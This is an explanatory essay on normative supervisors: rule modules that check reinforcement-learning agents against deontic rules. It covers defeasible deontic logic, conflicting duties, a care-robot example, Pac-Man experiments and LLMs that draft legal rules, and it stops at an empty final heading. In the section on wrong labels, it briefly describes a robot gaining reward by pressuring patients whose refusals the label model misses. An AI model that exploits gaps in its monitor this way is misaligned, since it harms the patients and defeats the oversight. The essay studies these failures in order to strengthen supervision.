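# Rule-based normative supervisors for learned agents and the resolution of conflicting duties

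## What a normative supervisor is

A normative supervisor is a software module, separate from the component that learned how to act, that checks a trained agent's actions against a written set of rules. These rules and any ranking among them make up the norm base. When an action would break a duty, the supervisor blocks or penalises it and records the rules involved. Researchers build supervisors for trained agents because nobody wrote down how these agents should behave, and it is hard to tell from their behaviour which duties influence it.

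For example, training might make a home care robot good at getting a patient to take their medicine on time. The robot reminds the patient about a dose, and the patient refuses and asks it to drop the matter. The robot has a duty to respect the refusal, which in this example means neither pressing the patient nor telling anyone else. It also has a duty to tell the doctor if skipping the dose is likely to cause harm. It can remind the patient again, withdraw, or call the doctor. If the medicine is a vitamin pill, only the duty of respect applies, so the robot should withdraw. Both duties apply if it is a blood thinner, and none of the three actions fulfils both.

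### Why a learned policy hides its duties

The robot's learned policy is the mapping from situations to actions that it acquired in training. In reinforcement learning, the usual method in this field, designers describe the world as a set of states (the patient is awake, the evening dose is still in the box), list the agent's possible actions, and assign a numerical reward to each action in each state. The agent tries different actions and gradually improves its estimates of the total reward each will bring. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a version called Q-learning, in which the finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

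The expected value of an action doesn't show how the designers weighted the reward and the penalty behind it, so it can't predict what a robot will do when its patients change. Leaving the doctor aside, suppose the designers give the robot 10 points when a patient takes the medicine and deduct 4 when it presses someone who has refused. If half of all refusing patients give in under pressure, pressing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 point. Withdrawing is worth 0, so the trained robot presses. Another team gives 6 points and deducts 2. Pressing is again worth 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 point, so their robot behaves the same way. But if both robots are trained where only 35 percent of refusing patients give in, the robot with the 10-point reward values pressing at −0.5 and withdraws, while the robot with the 6-point reward values it at 0.1 and keeps pressing.

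Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use the term "flattening problem" for what happens when one policy function absorbs both the pursuit of a goal and the limits on how to pursue it. An auditor then cannot find the grounds for a decision, and a patient who objects to it has no explicit rule to challenge. Limits that are only implicit in the policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. Verification is also harder, because a safety check has to cover the entire policy. Neufeld and colleagues add that changing a norm means retraining the policy from scratch.

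Keeping a separate score for each duty would help with the arithmetic above. It would help less with exceptions, priorities, and duties that arise only after a breach, which are awkward to express as rewards but fairly natural as rules.

### The basic loop

A supervisor of the kind that Neufeld and colleagues built runs through the same steps each time the agent is about to act. For the care robot they would go like this:

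1. The robot's sensors and records supply the situation (the patient has refused, the drug is a blood thinner) and the list of available actions.
2. The supervisor translates the situation into logical facts, finds the rules that apply to those facts, and derives the duties now in force.
3. It checks each available action against those duties.
4. It passes the verdict on. In this design the verdict is a list of compliant actions, from which the policy takes the one with the highest estimated reward.
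5. It logs the conclusions, so that someone can later see which rule ruled out which action.

If no action complies, the supervisor sends a list of the least bad ones instead.

The two components are largely independent. The policy contains no rules about refusals, and the norm base contains nothing about how to get patients to take medicine, so a hospital could replace the norm base without retraining the robot. The weak point is the first step, because the supervisor reasons only about the facts it receives. A fact such as "harm is likely" may well come from another learned component, and if that estimate is wrong, the supervisor will reach the wrong verdict even if its logic is flawless. Neufeld and colleagues are careful to describe the result as an amoral agent forced to act as a moral one might in certain contexts.

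### The vocabulary of duties

The terms come from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Islamic thinkers were comparing obligation with necessity by the tenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Ernst Mally published a symbolic system in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work made deontic logic a separate field. Neufeld and colleagues introduced their supervisor in 2021.

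An *obligation*, written O(p), is something the agent must do. For example, the robot must call the doctor if harm is likely. A *prohibition*, written O(¬p), is an obligation not to do something, such as the ban on pressing a patient who has refused. Unlike a necessary truth, an obligation can hold even when p is false. A *violation* occurs when O(p) holds but p is false, as when the robot reminds the patient again after the refusal, breaking the prohibition.

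*Permission* can be weak or strong. The robot has a weak permission to open the curtains because no rule forbids it. It has a strong permission when a rule explicitly makes an exception to a ban, such as a rule that lets it discuss the patient's medicine with a visiting nurse despite the general ban on telling anyone. If someone adds a ban on touching the furnishings to the norm base, the robot loses its weak permission to open the curtains. A strong permission survives a new ban unless the ban outranks it or admits no exceptions. Neither kind creates a duty, so the robot may also say nothing to the nurse.

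*Regulative norms* are rules that oblige, forbid or permit. They are usually written in terms such as "pressing the patient", which is not an action on the robot's list. *Constitutive norms* link these terms to the robot's actions by stating that one thing counts as another. For example, a reminder within an hour of a refusal counts as pressing the patient, and a call to the doctor about the refusal counts as telling someone else. The supervisor can then enforce the ban on pressing by removing reminders from the list for an hour after a refusal.

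A *contrary-to-duty obligation* comes into force when the agent breaks another duty. The robot must not press the patient, but if it does, it must also tell the patient that refusing is allowed. Such rules are common in law and medicine, but logicians have found them hard to formalize. Roderick Chisholm's example from 1963 has four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that every straightforward translation into standard deontic logic either produces a contradiction or makes one sentence follow from another. A supervisor needs a logic that avoids both problems if it is to keep giving useful guidance after a breach.

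### Duties that hold other things being equal

In the blood-thinner case, the robot cannot carry out both duties, so it seems wrong to say that it has both outright. It also seems wrong to say that one of them never existed. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished a *prima facie* duty from a "duty proper". A *prima facie* duty is a feature an act has because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would determine what the agent ought to do if no other morally significant feature were present. The duty proper is what the agent ought to do in the end, which depends on all such features together.

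In Ross's own example, you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. On the way you could prevent a serious accident, but you would miss the appointment. You should prevent the accident, but the promise still matters, and you feel some compunction and owe it to your friend to make up for breaking it. Ross disliked the term *prima facie* because it suggests a duty that only appears to exist at first sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes prima facie duties more plainly, as considerations for or against an act that one has to weigh against each other.

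The care robot has prima facie duties both to respect the refusal and to tell the doctor. If the duty to tell the doctor prevails, the overridden duty of respect creates a further duty, perhaps to let the patient know about the call. The robot has done nothing wrong, so this further duty is not a contrary-to-duty obligation, though it resembles one.

Ross also argued against judging acts only by the total good they produce. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross believed hardly anyone would feel bound to break the promise for one extra unit, and that only a much larger difference would justify it. A policy trained only to maximize total good would break the promise for that one unit. If designers add a penalty for broken promises, the policy will still break one whenever the extra good exceeds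 the penalty they chose.

Ross did not offer a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. He thought that no principle lets us deduce that an act is right on the whole, and that the final judgement resembles judging the beauty of a poem. This is awkward for an engineer, because a program needs a way to get from the applicable duties to a verdict. Every supervisor that handles conflicts therefore uses something Ross thought unavailable, whether a ranking, a count, a set of weights or a person to ask.

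### Conflicts and dilemmas

A *conflict of duties* is a case in which two applicable duties cannot both be fulfilled. Standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from such a case. The robot ought to respect the refusal and ought to report it, but reporting it means not respecting it. Under a common principle, if an act is obligatory, so is anything it brings with it, so the robot also has an obligation not to respect the refusal. Respecting the refusal is then both obligatory and forbidden, which another principle rules out. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot would have every possible duty. Defeasible deontic logic, which Neufeld and colleagues use, avoids this by letting a contrary rule block or outrank a rule's conclusion.

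Ranking the duties resolves many conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells Plato's example of a borrowed weapon whose owner is no longer in his right mind. One should repay debts and protect people from harm, and protecting people clearly comes first. If the robot's norm base likewise ranks "report likely harm" above "respect a refusal", calling the doctor complies with every duty still in force. But a fixed ranking is implausible, because some harms are mild and some promises matter a great deal. A ranking that suits the blood thinner may be wrong for a drug whose absence means a bad night's sleep. A norm base can include finer rules, such as one for serious harm and another for discomfort, but its designers then have more rules to write and rank.

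Here, a *dilemma* is a situation in which every available action breaks some duty that is in force. The robot in the blood-thinner case would face one if both duties stayed in force without a ranking, because reminding and withdrawing both leave the doctor uninformed, and calling overrides the patient. A better ranking would have prevented that dilemma, but no ranking can prevent some others. If the robot looks after two patients who both need an immediate call, and it can make only one call at a time, ranking doesn't help because the same duty applies to both patients and a rule cannot outrank itself. A single prohibition can also create a dilemma. Neufeld and colleagues tested their supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man with a ban on eating ghosts. When the character had a vulnerable ghost on either side, every possible move, including standing still, counted as eating one.

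Philosophers disagree about whether genuine moral dilemmas exist. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound theory leaves no room for them. Defenders of dilemmas point to people who would rightly feel guilty whichever way they chose, such as Sartre's student, torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Opponents reply that regret would be just as fitting and doesn't imply wrongdoing. An army medic who amputates a leg without enough anaesthetic, for example, regrets the pain but has done the right thing. A supervisor can run without settling this debate, because whether it faces a dilemma depends on its norm base and list of actions. But someone still has to decide whether the log should record the robot's call as "duty of respect violated" or "duty of respect overridden", and a hospital reviewing the incident would treat those two entries very differently.

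Jahn and colleagues describe a case similar to the robot's. A patient tells an AI therapy assistant about a plan to go to the park and self-harm, and asks it not to intervene. The assistant has one rule to report foreseeable self-harm and another to follow the patient's expressed wishes, and neither has priority. Their system permits both options and leaves the choice to the underlying agent, which may estimate how real the risk is or how likely an intervention is to succeed. This is a reasonable use of a learned model's abilities, but it means that the hardest decision in the example is made by the component whose reasons nobody can inspect.

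### Filter, penalty and guard

Rules can act on a learned policy before it chooses, while it trains, or after it has chosen.

A *filter* removes forbidden actions from the list before the policy chooses. When the patient refuses the vitamin pill, the filter removes "remind again" and "call the doctor", leaving the policy only "withdraw", no matter how many points it expects from a reminder. The supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues works this way. Filtering individual actions requires checking the whole list, which is easy for a game character with five moves but very difficult for an agent that can write any sentence. Jahn and colleagues avoid this problem by using rules that select permitted types of action, such as "report the risk", and leave the details to the agent.

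A *penalty* acts during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) runs the same supervisor while the agent learns and punishes the agent when the supervisor finds a violation. The care robot would lose points each time it pressed a patient who had refused, and would learn to avoid situations that lead there, which a filter alone cannot teach it. This turns the duty back into a number, so Neufeld uses methods that treat avoiding violations as a separate objective from the robot's ordinary task, and reports that the approach works regardless of the size of the punishment. After training, however, nothing checks individual actions unless the designers keep a supervisor in place.

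A *guard* checks the action the policy has chosen and either allows or rejects it. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for military robots is an early example. Jahn and colleagues use a guard to back up the rules that act before the choice. If the therapy assistant has decided to report the risk and proposes to dial a number, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service. A guard examines only one proposed action at a time, so it suits agents with too many possible actions to list. A rejection leaves the agent without an action, so the designers have to decide whether it tries again, takes a substitute from the guard, or does nothing. For the care robot, doing nothing amounts to withdrawing, and if the medicine is a blood thinner, that breaches the duty to tell the doctor.

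## Writing duties as rules and matching them to situations

The wording of a duty rarely matches an agent's list of actions, as with "pressing the patient". The Pac-Man agent that Neufeld and colleagues supervised can move north, south, east or west, or stop. Its supervisor receives only the characters' positions, the available moves, and whether each ghost is "scared", meaning Pac-Man can eat it. The supervisor therefore can't enforce a ban on eating ghosts until someone defines eating in terms of positions and moves. "Protect private data" is harder to define in terms of an office assistant's files and send commands, because whether sending a file breaches anyone's privacy depends on its contents, the recipient and the purpose.

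### From positions to a forbidden move

Constitutive norms close the gap. Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, written (2, 3), and a scared ghost is at (2, 5). The supervisor then goes through these steps:

1. The cell north of Pac-Man is (2, 4), and the ghost is one step from it. This counts as the ghost being "in north range".
2. When a scared ghost is in north range, moving north counts as eating it.
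3. The norm base forbids eating ghosts, so it also forbids moving north.

The second step can count a move as eating a ghost even when Pac-Man doesn't eat it, since the ghost moves at the same time and may well go somewhere else. Neufeld and colleagues chose a cautious definition, under which a move counts as eating if it could reasonably lead to it. A definition that required certainty would rarely block any move, because the ghosts wander at random. The strictness of the ban depends on this definition, so anyone reviewing a norm base has to read the definitions as closely as the duties.

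In the supervisor's logic, the last two steps become one rule:

scared(ghost), inNorthRange(ghost), O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬North)

This works because a ban covers every way of doing the forbidden thing, whereas a positive duty doesn't require every way of fulfilling it. If the care robot must inform the doctor, and a call and a message both count as informing, it doesn't have to do both. Neufeld and colleagues met a related problem when they added a rule about how Pac-Man should behave if it does eat a ghost. They needed a second rule in the opposite direction, from an assumed move north to eating, so a single "counts as" sentence can need more than one translation.

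### Two translators

Neufeld and colleagues put a translator on each side of the theorem prover, the program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. The front-end translator rewrites the game state as facts at every step, leaving out walls and food pellets because no norm refers to them.

The back-end translator turns the norm base into rules. These always include the ban on eating ghosts, but the translator rewrites the range rules at each step, and only for Pac-Man's current cell. Ignoring walls, each of the five moves has four cells from which a ghost could reach Pac-Man's destination in one step. That makes 20 range rules per ghost for the current cell, compared with 4,400 per ghost for all 220 cells of the maze. In the tests, the rule set rarely exceeded 50 rules, and the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

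A snapshot of the game doesn't show what Pac-Man did earlier. For norms that depend on the past, Neufeld and colleagues added persistent facts, such as a record that Pac-Man has already eaten a blue ghost. The care robot would also need persistent facts to apply the condition "within an hour of a refusal".

### When a label is wrong

Learning systems often rely on this translation having already been done. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes agents trained in a *labelled Markov decision process*, which adds a labelling function L to the usual model of states, actions and rewards. L(s) is the set of statements that hold in state s. Constitutive norms then determine from the labels whether the agent has committed a violation.

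The mathematics takes L as correct. In Pac-Man this is harmless, because the game supplies exact positions. A care robot has no such source.

Suppose the care robot uses a speech model that recognises 95 percent of refusals and wrongly reports a refusal in 2 percent of other conversations. In 1,000 conversations with 100 refusals, it will miss 5 refusals and report 18 that did not happen. In the 5 missed cases, the ban on pressing never comes into force, so the robot may remind the patient again and the log will contain no violation. After the 18 false reports, the robot withholds reminders that nobody refused. Missing a label switches a duty off if the label is a condition of that duty, but keeps a ban in force if the label belongs to an exception that should have lifted the ban.

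Training can make this worse. A robot that loses points only for labelled violations can score higher by pressuring patients whose refusals the speech model tends to miss, such as those who mumble.

Correct labels can also go out of date within a single step. In one of the Pac-Man games, Pac-Man and a blue ghost entered a cell with a power pellet at the same moment. The pellet made the ghost edible after Pac-Man moved but before the game determined which one was eaten, so Pac-Man ate a protected ghost without breaking any rule in its norm base. Neufeld and colleagues responded by adding constitutive norms that define "danger" zones and a ban on entering one when a ghost is near.

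### Rules written by hand

Experts have written most formal norm bases so far, and the work is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, estimate that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages of legal text a day, with a serious risk of burnout. Their figure comes from anecdotal reports, but they say that an experiment by Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, confirms it.

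Experts also disagree about how to translate the same text into formal rules. Horner and colleagues describe a test in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. Working independently, the coders agreed in meaning on about half of the terms and 3 percent of the rules. When they tried again with a common vocabulary, agreement rose to 85 percent for terms, but only to between 26 and 53 percent for rules. A project on traffic rules in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) tries to reduce this variation with fixed sentence patterns that lead coders to use the same formal term for phrases with the same meaning. Even so, two hospitals that adopt the same written policy could easily have robots that follow different rules.

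### What the EU AI Act demands of a logic

Legal text contains much more than "must" and "must not". For *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) went through the Act several times, listed the kinds of statement a formal version would have to express, and matched each to a type of logic.

| Feature | Example from the Act | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| Duties, bans and permissions | "shall", "shall not", "may" | Standard deontic logic |
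| Duties after a breach | Providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant high-risk system | Dyadic deontic logic, which has conditional obligations |
| Duties of particular parties | Providers, but not everyone, must have a quality management system | Logic of agency |
| Beliefs | The duty to correct begins when a provider has reason to think the system does not comply | Epistemic logic |
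| Time | Importers must check a system before putting it on the market | Temporal logic |
| Exceptions | A ban on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement, with listed exceptions | Non-monotonic logic, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion |
| Matters of degree | "strictly necessary" | Fuzzy logic |

These features often occur together. For example, a single sentence on the provider's duty to correct a system involves a breach, a particular party, a belief and a time limit. In first experiments, Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded the article on prohibited practices and some of the duties that follow a breach, and automated provers handled them correctly. Agency was harder, and for one logic that covers it, their software could not find a model to confirm that the encoding was consistent.

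Defeasible deontic logic covers duties, exceptions and duties that arise after a breach. An engineer can encode anything else the rules need as facts. For example, "the provider has reason to think the system does not comply" can be a single label that is either true or false. This keeps the rules simple, but whoever sets the label has to do all the reasoning about evidence and belief outside the part of the system that anyone can inspect.

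Laws and their definitions also change over time. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) covers the Korean rules for which firms count as small or medium-sized. Encoding one transitional provision and a once-only rule raised agreement with independent records by 5.1 percentage points for the 2015–2017 financial years.

### Language models as rule writers

Horner and colleagues tested whether language models could take over the coding. They used 22 passages on complaint handling from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code and compared the output with an expert-written set of 52 rules. In a typical pair, one rule forbids a supplier from closing a complaint and the other permits it if the customer consents.

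A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained further on other passages achieved the best balance. It wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. Those matches made up 80 percent of the model's rules and 69 percent of the experts'. Across all the comparisons with the expert version, the models never confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition.

These scores measure agreement with one expert encoding, and some of the mismatches were arguably improvements. For example, the experts left out the Code's requirement that suppliers explain their priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment, and models that included it lost marks. Even a perfect score would not mean much, given how little the Copyright Act coders agreed with one another. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

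Two of the failures matter more for a supervisor than the scores do. Models gave the same idea different names in different passages, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". The prover treats these as unrelated, so a fact recorded under one name never triggers a rule that uses the other. Cross-references failed in a similar way. The Code lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models invented a term for compliance with each clause, but no other rule established that the supplier had complied, so the permission could never apply. When the prompt listed the earlier terms, the models reused them where they didn't belong. Horner and colleagues also left out the superiority relation, because their passages rarely called for it. Their study therefore doesn't show how well models can write priorities between rules, which a supervisor needs for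 conflicts of duty.

Later systems add automatic checks. *DeonticBench* (2026) uses a language model to translate statutes and cases into Prolog, a logic programming language. If a program fails, the model gets the error messages and one more attempt. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) has a model write regulations as executable code and verify its own output. Without the verification loop, the code was invalid for all three regulations tested and every score fell to zero.

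Such checks show that rules run, but not that they are correct. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent draft rules from the EU's data protection regulation and four others score them. Human reviewers then examined 120 of the 400 samples that passed. The rules were most reliable where the law lists explicit conditions, as it does for the right to take one's data to another service.

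One of the failures concerns a manufacturer that hires an outside provider to run health checks on its machine operators. The provider may process medical data under an exception for occupational medicine, but the manufacturer's personnel department also wants the details, including anxiety scores and medication. The generated rules treated the whole programme as one data processor and so extended the provider's exception to the employer. The evaluator therefore concluded that the employer could lawfully store and use the data. Its logic was sound, but the drafting agent had left out a variable for who was processing the data. Nguyen and colleagues report that automated checks do not reliably catch this kind of error.

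The choice of logic also affects how well language models can write in it. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) gave two language models 103 reasoning problems, 47 of them typical of bioethics, and used a prover to check the formalised explanations. The best result, 77.67 percent, came from GPT-4o with a simple modal logic in which every obligation implies a permission. The models made more syntax errors with the richer logics, which can express duties that arise when another duty is breached.

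### Learning exceptions from data

Many norms are unwritten. Alcaraz reviews methods for extracting them from observed behaviour. Some of these methods treat an action as a possible norm once enough agents repeat it. Prohibitions are especially hard to extract because, if everyone obeys a ban, the records contain no violations or punishments, and the behaviour may be missing only because nobody wanted to do it.

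Alcaraz's own algorithm, ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star), is narrower. It takes a norm as given and learns when exceptions apply, producing a graph of arguments that Alcaraz's normative supervisor can use. It trains on records of past situations, each labelled with whether the agent made a certain decision. The graph has nodes for attribute values, such as "safety = high", and a target node for the decision. Nodes can attack one another. One extra node can attack only the target, so a value supports the decision by attacking that extra node.

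For a new case, ARIA removes every value that is not true of the case and works out which arguments survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if surviving arguments attack all of its attackers. If the target survives, ARIA predicts the decision. In Alcaraz's example, the decision is to rate a car "very good". The car's medium price supports the rating. It has only three doors, which would count against the rating, but it also has at least five seats, which defeats that objection. ARIA can also use nodes for absent facts to express conditions such as "one or the other but not both", but these nodes make the search longer.

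The result is far easier to read than a neural network, but Alcaraz measures its accuracy by how often it predicts the recorded label, and those labels can record bad decisions. If the nurses in a hospital's records routinely pressed patients to take vitamins they had refused, ARIA would learn that the duty of respect has an exception for vitamins. Someone still has to read the graph and decide which exceptions are acceptable.

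### Who decides what counts as likely harm

The care robot must tell the doctor if skipping a dose is likely to cause harm. Designers could make this exact with a constitutive norm under which a missed dose counts as likely harm if the estimated chance of a hospital admission within a month exceeds 5 percent, but someone would still have to choose that threshold. Alternatively, a pharmacist could list the drugs that count. The robot would then be predictable, but it would withdraw even from a patient with a severe deficiency who needs the vitamin pill. Fuzzy logic can record that harm is likely to degree 0.6, but the robot either calls the doctor or doesn't, so it also needs a cut-off.

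"Refusal" is no clearer. In one problem that Farjami and colleagues use, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The refusal isn't an autonomous decision, so it gives no reason to withhold treatment. A norm base can easily include a rule that a refusal counts only if the patient is competent, but the robot then needs a label for competence, which even doctors can find hard to judge.

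Horner and colleagues note that only the courts can give an authentic interpretation of a legal term, and only when the provision containing it comes up in a dispute. A supervisor has to apply the term long before then, so its definition of "likely harm" is a guess at what a court would accept. The hospital should know who made that guess and be ready to replace the definition after a ruling.

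## How defeasible deontic logic decides which duty holds

In the blood-thinner case, the care robot's norm base contains two rules about notifying the doctor. One forbids it because of the patient's refusal, and the other requires it because of the likely harm. The supervisor must use these rules, and any ranking between them, to determine what the robot may do. Standard deontic logic cannot resolve this conflict because one of its axioms rules out an action being both obligatory and forbidden.

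### Opposed duties in standard deontic logic

The axiom is O(p) → ¬O(¬p), which means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Let n stand for "the robot notifies the doctor". The likely harm gives O(n), and the axiom turns this into ¬O(¬n), which contradicts the O(¬n) that comes from the refusal. Dropping the axiom isn't enough to fix this, because the rest of the logic still lets obligations combine and spread to their consequences:

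1. O(n) and O(¬n) together give O(n ∧ ¬n), an obligation both to notify the doctor and not to.
2. In classical logic, n ∧ ¬n implies any statement q.
3. Whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so O(q).

Since q can be anything, the robot must open the curtains and must also leave them closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "deontic explosion". Its *Supplement to Deontic Logic* points out that the logic treats any conflict of duties as equivalent to a single obligation to do the impossible. The logic therefore can't distinguish a clash between two reasonable duties from an order to square the circle.

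Logicians can block the explosion by giving up any one of the three steps, but each repair also blocks harmless conclusions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. They must also visit Tom, and if they visit him, they must hand over a letter. Their duty to hand over the letter has nothing to do with Jones and should follow, but it doesn't under any of the three repairs. Newer "adaptive" logics avoid this by suspending the principles only for the duties that conflict. These logics allow conflicts without resolving them, and a supervisor needs some way for one duty to override another.

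### Facts, rules and priorities

Defeasible logic starts from rules that can lose to other rules. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, lists five ingredients:

- *Facts* are statements that the logic treats as indisputable, such as "refused" and "harmLikely".
- *Strict rules*, written with →, have no exceptions. "If the drug is warfarin, it is a blood thinner" is one.
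- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, give a conclusion that holds unless contrary evidence defeats it.
- *Defeaters*, written with ⇝, can block a conclusion but can't establish one. In Maher's example, a bird's heaviness is a reason not to conclude that it flies, but it isn't enough to conclude that it doesn't.
- The *superiority relation*, written with >, states which of two conflicting rules wins.

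The deontic version adds obligations and explicit permissions. Neufeld and colleagues take theirs from the work of Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, and run it on a theorem prover called SPINdle. The care robot's two rules look like this:

r1: refused ⇒ O(¬notify)

r2: harmLikely ⇒ O(notify)

A rule is *applicable* when everything in its condition holds, and *discarded* when the prover has shown that some part of the condition fails. The prover may conclude O(p) if both of these requirements are met:

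1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for O(p) is applicable.
2. For every rule s that points the other way, including defeaters, either s is discarded or some applicable rule t for O(p) is superior to s. If s is a defeater, t must be a strict or defeasible rule.

Neufeld and colleagues describe this kind of proof as an argument in three phases. The prover puts forward an applicable rule, collects all the counter-arguments, and rebuts each one, either by showing that its condition fails or by producing a stronger applicable rule.

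Different rules supporting a conclusion can each defeat a different opposing rule, so no single rule has to defeat them all. In Maher's example, one rule classes the platypus as a mammal because it is a monotreme, and another because it has fur. Two other rules class it as a non-mammal, one because it lays eggs and the other because it has a bill. If the monotreme rule outranks the egg rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, the platypus is a mammal, even though neither rule outranks both opposing rules.

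If the prover can't meet the two requirements, it normally records that O(p) is not provable. This is weaker than proving O(¬p), and the difference matters a great deal when two rules have no ranking.

### The blood thinner with a ranking

Suppose first that the medicine is the vitamin pill, so "refused" is the only relevant fact. Rule r1 is applicable and r2 is discarded. The prover derives O(¬notify), which means the robot must not call the doctor.

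With the blood thinner, "harmLikely" is also a fact. The designers have ranked the duty to report above the duty of respect, so r2 > r1. To prove O(notify), the prover goes through the three phases:

1. *Argument:* r2 is applicable.
2. *Counter-argument:* r1 is applicable and points the other way.
3. *Rebuttal:* r2 is superior to r1.

The robot must therefore call. The prover also tries to prove O(¬notify) from r1, but this fails because r2 is a counter-argument and no rule against notifying is superior to it. SPINdle's record of the inference lists r1 as defeated, which corresponds to "duty of respect overridden" in the hospital's log. Ross thought that an overridden duty leaves something behind, such as a duty to make amends. The logic doesn't do this automatically, but designers can add a rule for it, because obligations can appear in the conditions of other rules. For example, "refused,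 O(notify) ⇒ O(tellPatient)" would require the robot to tell the patient about the call.

### The blood thinner without a ranking

Suppose the designers forgot to rank the two rules. The prover again starts with r2 as its argument for O(notify), and r1 is still an applicable counter-argument. No rule is superior to r1, so the proof fails. The attempt to prove O(¬notify) fails in the same way, because no rule is superior to r2.

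Neither duty now holds. Governatori and colleagues define an action as weakly permitted when the prover has shown that its prohibition can't be derived, so calling the doctor and staying silent are both weakly permitted. In their example, one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires vehicles to enter in an emergency. If neither rule is ranked above the other, an ambulance responding to an emergency may either enter or stay out.

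The supervisor then passes both options to the learned policy. It still removes "remind again", because no rule opposes the ban on pressing. Suppose the robot earns 10 points when a patient takes the medicine and loses 1 point for the time a call takes. If the doctor persuades one patient in five, calling is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point, and the robot calls. If the doctor persuades one in twenty, calling is worth −0.5 points, and the robot withdraws. Neither calculation includes the danger of missing the dose.

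The list of permitted actions doesn't show the problem, because calling the doctor has the same status as opening the curtains, which no rule mentions. Since the list isn't empty, the supervisor also doesn't start its procedure for choosing the least bad action, which scores violations. Neufeld and colleagues have the supervisor treat the set of compliant actions as empty if the prover derives both a duty and its opposite, but two unranked defeasible rules never produce that result. Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic can't make an action both obligatory and forbidden unless the facts contain such a clash or the superiority relation runs in a circle. If it did this when the facts contained no clash, every applicable rule on either side would have a stronger applicable rule on the other. Following these from weaker to stronger in a finite set of rules would eventually lead back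 to an earlier rule, so the superiority relation would contain a circle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral theory can fail to guide action by recommending incompatible actions or by recommending nothing. If the ranking between two conflicting duties is missing, defeasible deontic logic recommends nothing instead of recommending incompatible actions. This is an improvement because the missing ranking no longer corrupts every other conclusion, but the robot still gets no guidance on the most important question, which is which duty to follow.

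Designers can find these gaps before deploying the robot by listing every pair of rules with opposite conclusions and no ranking between them, then checking whether the conditions of both rules could hold at once. SPINdle's inference record also shows which rules were applicable, so a supervisor could raise an alarm when rules on both sides apply and neither duty is provable.

### The blood thinner with a defeater

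The hospital may actually want to leave the choice open. It can then replace r2 with a defeater:

r3: harmLikely ⇝ O(notify)

The prover can't derive the ban, O(¬notify), because r3 counters r1 and no stronger rule overrides r3. It can't derive O(notify) either, because r3 is a defeater, and a defeater never establishes a duty. The robot may call or stay silent, just as it could without a ranking. But Neufeld and colleagues count a permission that comes from a defeater as strong, and a reviewer can find the exception in the norm base.

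Permissions can also trigger other rules. In the system of Governatori and colleagues, a rule with the condition "notifying is permitted" applies only if the prover has explicitly derived that permission. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that whenever the robot is permitted to notify the doctor, it must record its reasons for calling or not calling. An unranked r3 lifts the ban but doesn't establish the permission, so the new rule doesn't apply. To make it apply, the designers must also rank r3 above r1 and set the logic to count defeaters as permissions. The new rule also doesn't apply if the designers forget to rank r1 against r2, although a record would be even more useful in that case.

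A hospital that wants refusals to be final can make r1 a strict rule. No exception can then lift the ban, as long as "refused" is a fact. But the prover may instead infer "refused" from a defeasible rule, such as one under which saying no counts as refusing unless the patient is confused. The strict rule then has no more force than a defeasible one, as Maher explains, and an unranked opposing rule is enough to block a ban that looks absolute in the norm base.

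### Conflicts the prover can't see

The superiority relation only matters between rules with opposite conclusions. If r2 requires the robot to notify the doctor and another rule requires it to stay at the bedside, ranking one above the other has no effect, because "notify" and "stay" aren't opposites in the logic. The prover derives both duties and detects no conflict, even if the robot can't fulfill both because the only telephone is down the hall.

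Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues note the same difficulty for Pac-Man in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the first account of their system. An agent that can make only one move at a time can't fulfil obligations to make two different ones. Their norm base contained only prohibitions, so they needed no extra rules. The care robot would need a rule under which a duty to notify the doctor creates a duty not to stay at the bedside. The prover would then have two conflicting rules about staying, and a ranking between them would settle which one holds.

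### Duties that follow a breach

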